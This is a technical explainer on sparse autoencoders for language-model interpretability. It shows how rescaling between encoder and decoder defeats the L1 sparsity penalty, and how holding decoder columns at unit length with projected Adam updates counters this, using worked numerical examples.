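# Scale invariance between encoder and decoder under an L1 penalty in sparse autoencoders

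## The ReLU sparse autoencoder and its L1 penalty

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to reconstruct a language model's internal activation vectors from a few active features. Researchers use SAEs for interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model computes by looking inside it. The usual training loss combines the reconstruction error with an L1 penalty, which sums the SAE's hidden activations and so favors solutions in which few of them are active. The penalty measures sparsity only if the scale of the activations is fixed, and nothing in these two terms fixes it.

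Researchers want such a decomposition because a language model's individual neurons are poor units of study. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), a paper from Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space. The directions overlap, but few concepts are present at once, so they seldom interfere. If this is right, researchers should look for directions instead of neurons, and should expect more directions than dimensions. The paper's SAEs found directions that are more specific than any neuron. For example, Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one SAE unit is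 active, and no single neuron is similarly selective for Arabic script.

Researchers still disagree about how far this generalizes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, points out that the training objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity but doesn't directly reward recovering the concepts a model uses.

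### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let x be an activation vector with n entries, taken from one place in the language model on one token. The SAE has m hidden units, called latents, with m usually much larger than n. In the notation of Bricken and colleagues, it computes

x̄ = x − b_d

f = ReLU(W_e x̄ + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The encoder matrix W_e has one row per latent, and b_e holds one bias per latent. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers alone, so each entry of f is zero or positive. The decoder matrix W_d has one column per latent, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The decoder bias b_d comes off the input at the start and goes back on at the end, which means the SAE only has to model deviations from a fixed center. Training minimizes the average over a dataset X of

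‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

Here ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared length of the reconstruction error, and ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the activations, which needs no absolute values because no activation is negative. The L1 coefficient λ sets how heavily the loss weights this sum relative to the reconstruction error.

Values of λ do not carry over from one paper to another, because papers can scale the terms of the loss differently. Bricken and colleagues note that their code averages the squared error over the n entries of the vector but sums the L1 term over latents. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024) also divide the squared error by n, and in some runs divide it again by the average length of the inputs.

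Each latent has an encoder row w, a bias b and a decoder column d. Its activation is f = ReLU(w·x + b), where b absorbs the shift by b_d. The reconstruction is b_d plus the sum over latents of f times d. The row and bias therefore determine when the latent is on and how strongly, and the column determines the vector it adds to the reconstruction when it is on.

Older autoencoders often used the same weights for encoding and decoding. The standard SAE trains two separate sets together and doesn't force them to match. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated the Anthropic results in a comment published with the paper, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder row and its decoder column. Nanda's explanation is that a good detector must avoid responding to similar concepts, while a good decoder column should point along the concept's own direction.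 Bricken and colleagues saw the same pattern in three latents that respond to different kinds of base64 text (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). The three decoder columns are close together, but the encoder rows tilt away from one another.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than 200 SAEs, describes this design as the standard architecture. Its description also requires every decoder column to have length 1, a detail from 2023 that the formulas above omit. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) got better reconstructions at equal sparsity from an alternative called TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents on each input. The ReLU design is still in use. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) lists it as one of three major types, and *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based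 Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) trains its SAEs in the 2023 style.

### A forward pass in numbers

This example uses two input dimensions, two latents, b_d = 0, λ = 0.1 and the input x = (2.2, 1.6). A real SAE would have more latents than input dimensions.

| | Row w | Bias b | w·x + b | Activation f | Column d | Vector added, f·d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | (1, −0.75) | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | (1, 0) | (1.0, 0) |
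| Latent 2 | (0, 1.25) | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.9, 1.2) |

Adding the last column gives x̂ = (1.9, 1.2). The error is (0.3, 0.4), and its squared length is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. The activations sum to 2.5, so the penalty is 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25. The loss on this input is 0.5. It would be 0.375 if the squared error were averaged over the two entries, as in the Anthropic code.

Both latents are active here. On the input (1, 2), latent 1 would receive 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which ReLU would turn into 0, so latent 2 alone would have to reconstruct the input. The rows also show why the vector that detects a feature can differ from the one that represents it. Latent 1's row is perpendicular to latent 2's column, so adding more of latent 2's direction to the input does not change latent 1. A row copied from latent 1's own column, (1, 0), would respond to part of that addition.

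### Measuring sparsity and reconstruction

L0, the average number of latents active per input, measures sparsity directly. In the example, two latents are active on the input (2.2, 1.6) and one on (1, 2). Karvonen and colleagues give 20 to 200 as the typical L0 range for SAEs on language models and recommend comparing SAEs at several values within it, because many other scores change with L0.

The squared reconstruction error is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on the length of the activation vectors. Gao and colleagues divide it by the error from always predicting the average activation vector. This normalized reconstruction error is 0 for a perfect SAE and 1 for one that does no better than predicting the average. In the worked example, if the average vector were zero, predicting it would give an error on x of 2.2² + 1.6² = 7.4, so the normalized error would be 0.25 / 7.4,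 or about 0.03.

Even a small reconstruction error can affect information the language model needs, so researchers also replace x with x̂ while the model runs and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. The loss recovered compares the model's cross-entropy loss, the standard measure of its prediction error, with the original activations, with the SAE's reconstructions, and with zeros in place of the activations.

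loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

An SAE that always outputs zero scores 0%, and a perfect one scores 100%. In the 2023 work, an SAE with 4,096 latents recovered 79% and one with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%.

The loss recovered score depends heavily on how much the zeros raise the loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured an original loss of 2.5426 for Gemma-7B, an open Google model. At layer 6 of the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads and adds to, one SAE raised the loss to 3.1847 and zeros raised it to 16.1549, for a score of 95.3%. An SAE on the output of the same layer's MLP, a block of neurons inside the layer, raised the loss to just 2.6179, but zeros raised it to just 2.7764, so the score was 67.8%. The SAE with the better score did more than eight times as much harm to the model's predictions. Gao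 and colleagues object to the measure for this reason. Their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2% on GPT-4, yet GPT-4 with the SAE in place predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Loss recovered is a fair way to compare SAEs at one site in one model, but it is a poor absolute measure of an SAE's quality.

### Training

Gradient descent trains the autoencoder by computing the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, moving each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeating on fresh data.

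This is why the loss contains L1 when the quantity of interest is L0. If an activation falls from 1.5 to 1.4, the number of active latents does not change, so a penalty on the count has zero slope and gradient descent cannot reduce it. The sum of activations does fall, by 0.1, and keeps falling until ReLU switches the latent off. The L1 penalty therefore pushes every active latent steadily toward zero, and a latent stays on only if it improves reconstruction enough to offset the penalty. L1 is an imperfect substitute because it also depends on how large the activations are. One latent at 2.0 incurs the same penalty as twenty latents at 0.1. Later work found ways to estimate a usable slope for the count itself. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), for example, does this with an activation function that has a learned threshold.

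Most SAE training uses a refinement of gradient descent called Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced. For every single weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. With g as the current gradient, each step updates

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

and then moves the weight by −α · m / √v, apart from a correction for starting both averages at zero and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba suggest β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and α = 0.001.

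Adam divides by √v separately for each coordinate, so a weight with a steady gradient of 10 and a weight with a steady gradient of 0.01 both move by about α per step. Kingma and Ba show that multiplying all gradients by a constant leaves the steps unchanged. Because Adam scales each entry of a decoder column separately, the column generally does not move in the direction of its own gradient. And because m carries over from step to step, an old gradient keeps moving a weight for some time. The Gated SAE experiments on Gemma-7B removed this last effect by setting β₁ = 0, which leaves only the average of squares.

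Latents often die during training, meaning that they no longer activate on any input. When w·x + b is negative on every input, ReLU's output and slope are both zero, so the latent's encoder row, bias and decoder column stop receiving gradients and it usually stays dead. In the 4,096-latent SAE of Bricken and colleagues, 168 latents were active on none of 100 million tokens. The share of dead latents can be much higher in larger SAEs. Gao and colleagues, who count a latent as dead if it hasn't activated for 10 million tokens, found up to 90% dead without countermeasures and 7% in their largest SAE with them. For ReLU SAEs on Gemma-7B, the share of live latents ranged from under 1% to 99.9%, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues found little pattern to which runs did badly.

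The number of latents counted as dead depends on how long one waits for them to fire. In experiments on synthetic data, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports latents that look dead over the chosen window but still fire occasionally. Bricken and colleagues resampled dead latents at four points in training. They pointed each one at an input that the SAE reconstructed badly, gave it a short encoder row so that it would fire only weakly at first, and reset Adam's averages for the changed weights.

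### What sets the size of an activation?

Researchers interpret the size of activations as well as whether they are zero. Only 25% of tokens are Arabic where the Arabic-script latent is barely active, compared with 98% where its activation is above 5. The scale of these activations depends on the encoder row and bias, which are trained to lower the loss. In the worked example, the reconstruction error depends on the vector that latent 2 adds, (0.9, 1.2), which has length 1.5. The penalty depends on the latent's activation, which is also 1.5. The two numbers are equal only because the example gives latent 2 a decoder column of length 1, which no term in the loss requires. This leaves open what determines the size of the activation when the column's length is free to change.

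## How rescaling lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction

If the length of a decoder column is unconstrained, the loss does not determine the size of the latent's activation. Making the activation ten times smaller and the column ten times longer leaves the reconstruction unchanged and cuts the latent's L1 penalty to a tenth. This rescaling can be repeated indefinitely, and each repetition lowers the loss further.

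### The symmetry for one latent

Rescaling a latent by a number c > 0 means dividing its encoder row w and bias b by c and multiplying its decoder column d by c. The input to ReLU changes from z = w·x + b to z/c, which has the same sign as z because c is positive. If z is negative or zero, ReLU returns 0 before and after. If z is positive, ReLU returns z before and z/c after. In both cases

ReLU(z/c) = ReLU(z)/c

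The new activation is therefore f/c, and the latent still adds (f/c)(cd) = fd to the reconstruction. This holds on every input, so rescaling changes neither the reconstruction error nor the loss recovered. It doesn't change L0 either, because f/c is positive whenever f is. Only the latent's penalty changes, from λf to λf/c.

Latent 2 of the earlier worked example has row (0, 1.25), bias −0.5 and column (0.6, 0.8), and its activation on the input (2.2, 1.6) is 1.5. Rescaling by c = 10 gives it row (0, 0.125), bias −0.05 and column (6, 8). Its activation falls to 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15, but its contribution to the reconstruction is still 0.15 × (6, 8) = (0.9, 1.2). Rescaling both latents this way lowers the penalty from 0.25 to 0.025. The squared error stays at 0.25, so the loss drops from 0.5 to 0.275. At c = 100 the loss is 0.2525.

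The bias has to shrink along with the row. If only the row became ten times smaller, latent 2 would receive 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 on this input and switch off.

Each latent has its own c, so an SAE with m latents belongs to a family of SAEs with m free scales. All members of the family compute the same reconstructions, but their penalties differ. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) call this property homogeneity in *Aligned Training* and count it among the reasons SAEs trained from different random seeds end up with different weights.

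### A loss without a minimum

Suppose an SAE has average reconstruction error R and average activation sum P, so its loss is R + λP. Rescaling every latent by c turns the loss into R + λP/c, which approaches R as c grows. This is true of any SAE, including those that reconstruct as well as the architecture allows, so the lower limit of the loss is the lowest reachable reconstruction error for every λ.

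No useful SAE with finite weights attains this limit. The loss equals R only if P is zero, which requires every latent to be off on every training input. The SAE then always outputs b_d and can do no better than predict the average activation vector. Any SAE that reconstructs better than that has P above zero, so rescaling it with c slightly above 1 lowers its loss. The loss therefore has no local or global minimum at which any latent fires on a training input.

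The limit also doesn't depend on sparsity. An SAE with 2n latents can copy an n-entry input perfectly. For each entry t, one latent computes ReLU(t), another computes ReLU(−t), and the decoder outputs the difference, which is t. One latent of each pair is on for nearly every input, so L0 is about n. For activation vectors with 768 entries, that is far above the 20 to 200 that Karvonen and colleagues give as typical. If the entries are neuron activations, each latent is just the positive or negative part of one neuron. Rescaling still brings the loss of this SAE arbitrarily close to zero. A sparse SAE with a small reconstruction error can also reach a low loss, but any advantage its sparsity gives it in the loss shrinks toward zero as both SAEs are rescaled.

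### Rebuilding the number 1

Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate the L1 penalty with an SAE that has one latent and has to reconstruct the number 1. With λ = 1 and a decoder of length 1, the best it can do is 0.5. Letting the decoder have any fixed length D shows how the column's length interacts with the penalty. The loss is

(1 − fD)² + λf

Let s = fD be the reconstruction, which is also the scaled activation. Then f = s/D, and the loss becomes

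(1 − s)² + (λ/D)s

Its slope in s is −2(1 − s) + λ/D, which is zero at

s = 1 − λ/(2D)

If D is λ/2 or less, this formula gives zero or a negative number, and the best choice is to leave the latent off. For λ = 1 the results are as follows.

| Length D | Best activation f | Reconstruction fD | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
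| 10 | 0.095 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.095 | 0.0975 |
| 100 | 0.00995 | 0.995 | 0.000025 | 0.00995 | 0.009975 |

In the rewritten loss, λ and D appear only as the ratio λ/D, so lengthening a latent's decoder column has the same effect as lowering its L1 coefficient. For example, a latent with D = 10 and λ = 1 has the same trade-off as one with D = 1 and λ = 0.1.

In a full SAE, a latent with activation f and decoder column d adds a vector of length f‖d‖ to the reconstruction and incurs a penalty of λf, so its effective coefficient is λ/‖d‖. The λ that the researcher sets is therefore only nominal, and the pressure toward sparsity differs between latents whose decoder norms differ. A latent whose column has length 10 incurs a tenth of the penalty that a latent whose column has length 1 incurs for adding a vector of the same length. When two latents could both account for part of an input, the lengths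 of their columns affect which one the encoder learns to use, regardless of which describes the input better.

### Shrinkage with the scale fixed

The row for D = 1 shows a different defect of the L1 penalty. The column's length is fixed there, so rescaling is impossible, but the reconstruction is still 0.5 instead of 1. This underestimation of active latents is called shrinkage. It arises because squared error is flat near its minimum. Lowering the reconstruction from 1 to 0.99 adds only 0.0001 to the squared error but reduces the penalty by 0.01, so the total loss falls. Lowering it further continues to reduce the loss until the gap reaches λ/(2D). Shrinkage doesn't increase sparsity here, since the latent is active at both 0.5 and 1.

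Rescaling D = 1 and f = 0.5 by a factor of 10 gives D = 10 and f = 0.05. The reconstruction is still 0.5 and the squared error still 0.25, but the penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.05, so rescaling alone lowers the loss from 0.75 to 0.30. With D fixed at 10, raising f to its optimal value of 0.095 then moves the reconstruction to 0.95 and lowers the loss to 0.0975. Shrinkage decreases in this second step because the effective penalty coefficient is a tenth of what it was at D = 1.

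Rescaling therefore reduces shrinkage by weakening the penalty that causes it. For this reason alone, an SAE with unconstrained columns can reconstruct better than a constrained one at the same nominal λ. Its better reconstruction is evidence in its favor only if its L0 is no higher than the constrained SAE's.

Shrinkage remains even when the scale is fixed. Rajamanoharan and colleagues keep decoder columns at unit length and measure the remaining bias with γ, where 1/γ is the multiplier for an SAE's reconstructions that minimizes the squared error. An unbiased SAE has γ = 1, and the one-latent example at D = 1 has γ = 0.5. In their experiments, scaling the activations back up after training is not enough, because the penalty can also worsen the encoder and decoder directions. Their Gated SAE splits the encoder into a gate, which determines whether a latent is on, and a magnitude path, which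 estimates its activation's size. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate.

### How training lengthens the column

The symmetry shows that a lower loss exists, but not that gradient descent will move toward it. Gradient descent does so because the penalty lowers f, which makes the latent's contribution to the reconstruction too short. Let r = x − x̂ be the reconstruction error. The gradient of the squared error with respect to d is the average of −2fr, so a descent step moves d in the direction of r on the inputs where the latent is active. Because the latent's contribution is too short, r tends to have a positive component along d, and the step therefore lengthens d. With a longer d, a smaller f gives the same reconstruction, so the penalty lowers f further and the process repeats.

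The symmetry also gives an exact law for this growth under gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps, where each parameter changes at a rate equal to minus its gradient. Here b is the trained bias, x is the input minus b_d, and F is the latent's mean activation over the training data.

Consider how the loss L changes as c increases from 1. The latent's penalty is λF/c, and no other term depends on c, so the slope at c = 1 is −λF. One can also compute this slope from the parameters. As c increases from 1, d changes at the rate d, w at the rate −w and b at the rate −b. The chain rule then gives

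d·∇_d L − w·∇_w L − b∇_b L = −λF

Under gradient flow, ‖d‖² changes at the rate −2d·∇_d L, and the corresponding formulas hold for ‖w‖² and b². Multiplying the equation by −2 gives

rate of change of (‖d‖² − ‖w‖² − b²) = 2λF

Without a penalty, the right side is zero, and the difference between the squared decoder norm and the squared size of the encoder weights, ‖w‖² + b², stays at its initial value. A penalty makes this difference grow as long as the latent is alive. A shrinking encoder can account for some of the growth, but ‖w‖² + b² cannot fall below zero, so sustained growth requires the decoder norm to increase.

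The growth slows down because its rate is proportional to the activation, which is shrinking. In the one-latent example with an input of 1 and no bias, f = w. Once D is large, f is close to 1/D and the shortfall is close to λ/(2D), so D grows at a rate of about λ/D², and D³ is roughly 3λt after time t. The column grows without limit, but only as the cube root of time, so reaching length 100 takes about a thousand times as long as reaching length 10. A real training run stops while the column is still growing, so the final decoder norm and the effective L1 coefficient depend on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on λ.

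Practical training follows the law only roughly. Finite steps add second-order terms to each squared norm. Adam departs further from gradient flow because its updates do not point along the gradient, so the chain-rule identity no longer determines the growth. Its steps also stay about the same size when a steady gradient becomes small, so columns may lengthen faster than the cube-root rule suggests, although gradient noise counteracts this.

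A latent can also die before its column has grown. In the one-latent example with λ = 1, if the column starts at length 0.5 or less, any positive activation adds more to the penalty than it removes from the reconstruction error. If the latent switches off, its mean activation is zero and, by the growth law, its column stops growing.

Brzozowski and Chung describe dead latents as another symptom of an underconstrained training problem. About 20% of the latents are dead in their standard ReLU SAEs with some 4,000 latents. Rescaling cannot explain these dead latents, because it never switches a latent off and because the penalty used in training weights each activation by its decoder norm, so rescaling leaves the penalty unchanged.

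### Which encoders and penalties have the symmetry?

The proof uses one property of the ReLU activation function σ, that σ(z/c) = σ(z)/c for every positive c. Setting c = z for a positive z gives σ(z) = zσ(1), and the same argument works for negative z. Any function with this property must therefore be a straight line on each side of zero, with the two lines meeting at zero. ReLU, leaky ReLU (which has a small slope below zero) and the absolute value all have this form. Other functions break the exact symmetry, but that does not always stop rescaling from undermining the penalty.

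The JumpReLU function returns z when z exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. If θ stays fixed while w and b shrink, the latent fires on fewer inputs. If training can also adjust θ, dividing it by c restores the scale invariance. A fixed positive threshold limits how far rescaling can lower the L1 penalty, because every active latent has an activation above θ and the penalty therefore cannot fall below λθ times the number of active latents.

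*Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) predicts the same scale ambiguity as with L1 regularization for a related "shrink" function, which sets small values to zero and pulls large ones toward zero. The prediction holds exactly for a one-sided shrink function, which behaves like a ReLU with a bias, because the bias can serve as the threshold. A two-sided function with a fixed threshold is less subject to the ambiguity because a single bias cannot move both cutoffs inward.

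**Gated encoders.** Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that when the gate and magnitude path of a gated SAE share a direction, as they do in their version, the encoder is equivalent to a JumpReLU whose threshold is a combination of the two biases. Dividing both biases by c therefore divides the threshold by c, so the threshold needs no separate adjustment.

One could also lower the penalty without changing the decoder, by shrinking the gate's weights and compensating in the magnitude path, because the gate only tests whether a number is positive. The training loss includes an auxiliary term that prevents this by requiring the decoder to reconstruct the input from the gate's own outputs. This works only if the decoder norm is fixed, since a longer decoder column would let smaller gate outputs reconstruct the input equally well.

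The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), was common in older autoencoders and does not have this scaling symmetry. Dividing w and b by a large c moves the activation toward 1/2, not toward zero. But a very negative bias has an effect similar to rescaling. The sigmoid is close to e^z when z is very negative, so subtracting k from the bias multiplies the activation by about e^(−k), and lengthening the decoder column by a factor of e^k compensates. The reconstruction changes because an exponential does not level off at high inputs as a sigmoid does. The penalty can still approach zero while the SAE keeps the reconstructions that exponential units can produce.

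*Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, describes a different sparsity penalty that compares a unit's average activation with a small target such as 0.05. That penalty is lowest when the average equals the target, so driving activations to zero raises it.

Tying the weights removes the rescaling symmetry, because the encoder row and the decoder column are then the same vector, and one cannot shrink while the other grows. In the one-latent example, the activation becomes D and the reconstruction D², so the loss is (1 − D²)² + λD. With λ = 1, it has a minimum at D ≈ 0.84, where the reconstruction is about 0.70. The penalty still shrinks the reconstruction below its target of 1, but the column has a finite optimal length.

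*Representation Learning* mentions tying the decoder's weights to the encoder's for a similar purpose in contractive autoencoders, which penalize how strongly the encoder's outputs respond to small changes in the input. A weak encoder followed by a strong decoder could evade that penalty too, and according to a footnote, the weights are shared to avoid degenerate solutions. Tying is a serious limitation for SAEs on language models, since the best direction for detecting a latent often differs from its best decoder direction.

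Brzozowski and Chung propose a looser tie between encoder and decoder that forces w·d = 1 for every latent. This reduces the number of dead latents but does not fix the scale, because rescaling leaves w·d unchanged: (w/c)·(cd) = w·d.

A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, so shrinking its activations doesn't lower the loss. Rescaling a single latent still changes its rank among the activations and may change whether it makes the top k, so only rescaling all latents by the same factor leaves the SAE's output unchanged. Gao and colleagues call unit-length columns optional for TopK but use them in all their experiments because doing so slightly improves the squared error.

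Replacing the L1 penalty with a different function of the activations seldom helps. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, point out that rescaling can shrink any smooth penalty whose minimum is at zero, and that adding nonlinear layers to the decoder generally does not fix this. Penalties closer to a count are harder to lower. If the penalty is the sum of f^p over the activations f, with p between 0 and 1, then multiplying the decoder columns by c and dividing the activations by c divides the penalty by c^p. With p = 0.5, making a column 100 times longer reduces that latent's penalty only tenfold. At p = 0 the penalty is the number of active latents, which rescaling cannot change.

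### The same problem in sparse coding

The scaling problem appeared in sparse coding before SAEs were applied to language models. Sparse coding represents each input as a weighted sum of a few learned vectors. It needs no encoder because an optimizer finds the weights, or coefficients, separately for each input. If the learned vectors are longer, the optimizer can find smaller coefficients, so the symmetry holds without any condition on an activation function. SAEs have the same symmetry because a ReLU encoder can also produce the smaller coefficients.

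Olshausen and Field trained 192 such vectors on small patches of nature photographs in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996). The vectors came to resemble the patterns that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to. They minimized the squared error plus a sparseness term, for which they tried several functions, including the absolute value. According to a figure caption, they also adjusted the length of each vector during training so that all coefficients kept equal variance. This controls the scale through the activations, since coefficients with a fixed variance cannot all shrink toward zero.

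*Non-negative Sparse Coding* (Hoyer, 2002) explains why a rule that fixes the scale is necessary. Without one, scaling the learned vectors up and the coefficients down always lowers the objective, so the vectors grow without bound, the coefficients tend to zero, and the solution does not depend on the sparseness term. Hoyer credits Olshausen and Field with fixing the variance of the coefficients and George Harpur with fixing the lengths of the vectors, and adopts fixed lengths.

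An experiment in the same paper illustrates what is lost without the sparseness term, although Hoyer ran it for another purpose. The data were 3 × 3 images made by adding up ten patterns (six single bars and four double bars). With the sparseness term and unit-length vectors, the method recovered all ten. Non-negative matrix factorization, which minimizes only the reconstruction error, never found them all. The six single bars can already reconstruct every image perfectly, so learning the double bars doesn't reduce the error any further. Once rescaling has removed the penalty's effect, a sparse objective also minimizes only the reconstruction error.

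*Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (Mairal, Bach and colleagues, 2009) describes it as common practice to keep each dictionary vector's length at or below 1, because arbitrarily large vectors would lead to arbitrarily small coefficients. An upper limit is enough, since the penalty only favors making the vectors longer.

Researchers working on language models describe the problem similarly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues write that scaling down the encoder's outputs and scaling up the decoder norms reduces the sparsity term arbitrarily without changing reconstructions or sparsity. Gao and colleagues say that the L1 loss "can be gamed by making the latents arbitrarily small". Lu and colleagues prevent this rescaling by adding the squared size of the decoder weights to the loss, a form of weight decay. In their October 2026 survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues give the identity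 for a single latent and discuss the shrinkage of active latents separately. They conclude that training must constrain the decoder norms or account for them in the penalty.

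## Holding decoder columns at unit length

The most direct way to stop rescaling is to hold every decoder column at unit length, ‖d‖ = 1, throughout training. This unit-norm constraint allows only the rescaling c = 1, which changes nothing. The activation f then equals the length of the vector the latent adds to the reconstruction, and every latent has the same effective L1 coefficient, λ.

The constraint doesn't rule out any reconstruction, because rescaling with c = 1/‖d‖ brings any column to length 1 without changing the SAE's output. The encoder rows and biases remain free, and they alone determine the size of the activations.

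Ordinary gradient descent would break the constraint at the first step, because a step on d generally changes both its direction and its length.

### One training step

Researchers usually enforce the constraint by adding two operations to the training step, one before Adam updates the column and one after. For a column d of length 1, the step runs as follows.

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to d.
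2. Subtract the part of g that is parallel to d. This leaves the projected gradient, g⊥ = g − (g·d)d.
3. Take an Adam step with g⊥ in place of g.
4. Divide the column by its new length.

The number g·d is the rate at which the loss changes as the column gets longer, and (g·d)d is the part of the gradient that points along the column. Subtracting it leaves a vector perpendicular to d, so a very small step along that vector turns the column and barely changes its length. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) describes the same sequence of projection, optimizer step and renormalization. If the column's length is not exactly 1, the subtracted part is (g·d)d/‖d‖², as in the code from *Training SAEs*, a practitioner's guide by Stevens (last updated November 2025).

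The encoder and the biases take ordinary Adam steps. The decoder columns must also start at length 1, so Gao and colleagues normalize them at initialization. When Bricken and colleagues resample a dead latent, they scale its new column to length 1.

The earlier worked example can supply the numbers. On the input (1, 2), latent 1 is off and latent 2 has activation 1.25 × 2 − 0.5 = 2. Its column is (0.6, 0.8), so the reconstruction is (1.2, 1.6), the error r is (−0.2, 0.4) and the squared error is 0.2. The penalty doesn't depend on d, so the gradient comes from the squared error alone:

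g = −2fr = −4 × (−0.2, 0.4) = (0.8, −1.6)

Here g·d = 0.48 − 1.28 = −0.8, so the parallel part is −0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.48, −0.64). Subtracting it gives g⊥ = (1.28, −0.96), which has length 1.6.

On its first step, Adam moves each weight by α opposite to the sign of its gradient, whatever the gradient's size. With α = 0.1, which is far too large for real training but makes the changes visible, the first entry of the column falls by 0.1 and the second rises by 0.1. The table shows how the column changes during the step, with the encoder held fixed.

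| | Column d | Length | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.2 |
| After the Adam step | (0.5, 0.9) | 1.030 | 0.04 |
| After dividing by the length | (0.486, 0.874) | 1 | 0.064 |

The division undoes some of the improvement. Unlike the rescaling in the previous section, it leaves the encoder row and bias unchanged, so the vector that latent 2 adds shrinks from length 2.06 to 2. To make the vector longer, the encoder has to produce a larger activation, which raises the L1 penalty. The constraint therefore restores the trade-off that training can avoid when the columns are free.

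### Why Adam needs the projected gradient

With plain gradient descent, the projection would make little difference. Costa and Tolooshams show that a gradient step of size η followed by normalization changes a unit column by −η(g − (g·d)d), plus terms of order η², so normalization alone removes almost all of the parallel part. In the example, a plain gradient step with η = 0.01 turns the column by 0.917 degrees with the projection and 0.909 degrees without it.

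Unlike plain gradient descent, Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and scales the update to each entry of a decoder column separately. Bricken and colleagues at first reset every column to length 1 after each step. They point out that the reset discards any change in length, so the gradient Adam uses differs from the true gradient of the constrained problem.

The difference doesn't fade as training converges. The previous section derived that d·∇_d L − w·∇_w L − b∇_b L = −λF, where F is the latent's mean activation. At a solution of the constrained problem, the encoder gradients are zero and the decoder gradient has no perpendicular part, so the identity gives

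g = −λF d

The raw gradient is thus still nonzero at the solution, and every descent step would lengthen the column. In the one-latent example with λ = 1 and the column fixed at length 1, the best activation is 0.5, where the gradient with respect to the column's length is −0.5.

If Adam receives this gradient, the later reset may not undo all of its effect. Consider latent 2 on the other input, (2.2, 1.6), where its activation is 1.5 and the error is (0.3, 0.4). Its gradient is (−0.9, −1.2), which is −1.5 times its column. The projected gradient is therefore zero, and the column stays where it is. Without the projection, Adam's first step adds 0.1 to both entries of the column, because it ignores the relative sizes of the gradient's entries. The column becomes (0.7, 0.9), and the reset rescales it to (0.614, 0.789). The column has rotated by one degree, even though the gradient had no component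 perpendicular to it, and the squared error has risen slightly, from 0.25 to 0.2509.

The part of the gradient parallel to a decoder column also distorts updates through Adam's running averages. It increases the average of squared gradients, which shrinks the steps that turn the column. It stays in the average of gradients even after the column has turned, and then pulls the column back toward its old direction.

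These effects are probably modest in real training. Gradients from small batches are noisy, and when the noise dominates the average of squares and is similar across entries, Adam divides all entries by about the same number. A steady parallel gradient then produces a nearly parallel step, which the reset removes. That would fit the report by Bricken and colleagues that removing the parallel part before the step gave "a small but real reduction in total loss", though they give no figure. They also say they ran no rigorous ablations of their changes to the autoencoder, which they made at different times and which can interact. The case for the projection therefore rests more on the argument about Adam than on measurements.

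### Why the length still needs a reset

Once the gradient has no parallel part, the reset might look redundant. It isn't, because a step perpendicular to the column still makes the column longer. By Pythagoras's theorem, a plain gradient step from a column of length 1 gives

‖d − ηg⊥‖² = 1 + η²‖g⊥‖²

With gradient (1.28, −0.96) and η = 0.1, the column's squared length rises from 1 to 1.0256. A step perpendicular to the column can't shorten it, so without a reset to unit length, the column keeps growing as long as it moves.

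Adam's step may not be perpendicular to the column, even when the projected gradient is. In the first example, the projected gradient was perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8), but Adam's step was (−0.1, 0.1), which has a component of 0.02 along the column. The squared length therefore rose by 0.06, with 0.04 coming from that component and 0.02 from the squared length of the step. With other gradients the component can be negative, so Adam can also shorten a column. Momentum adds to the mismatch because Adam's average includes past gradients, which were perpendicular to earlier positions of the column rather than its current one.

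Nanda (2023) reports in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* that the replication code removed the part of each gradient parallel to its decoder column but, by mistake, never reset the columns to unit length. As a result, the decoder norms carried "some real signal", which Nanda warns may have affected the other results.

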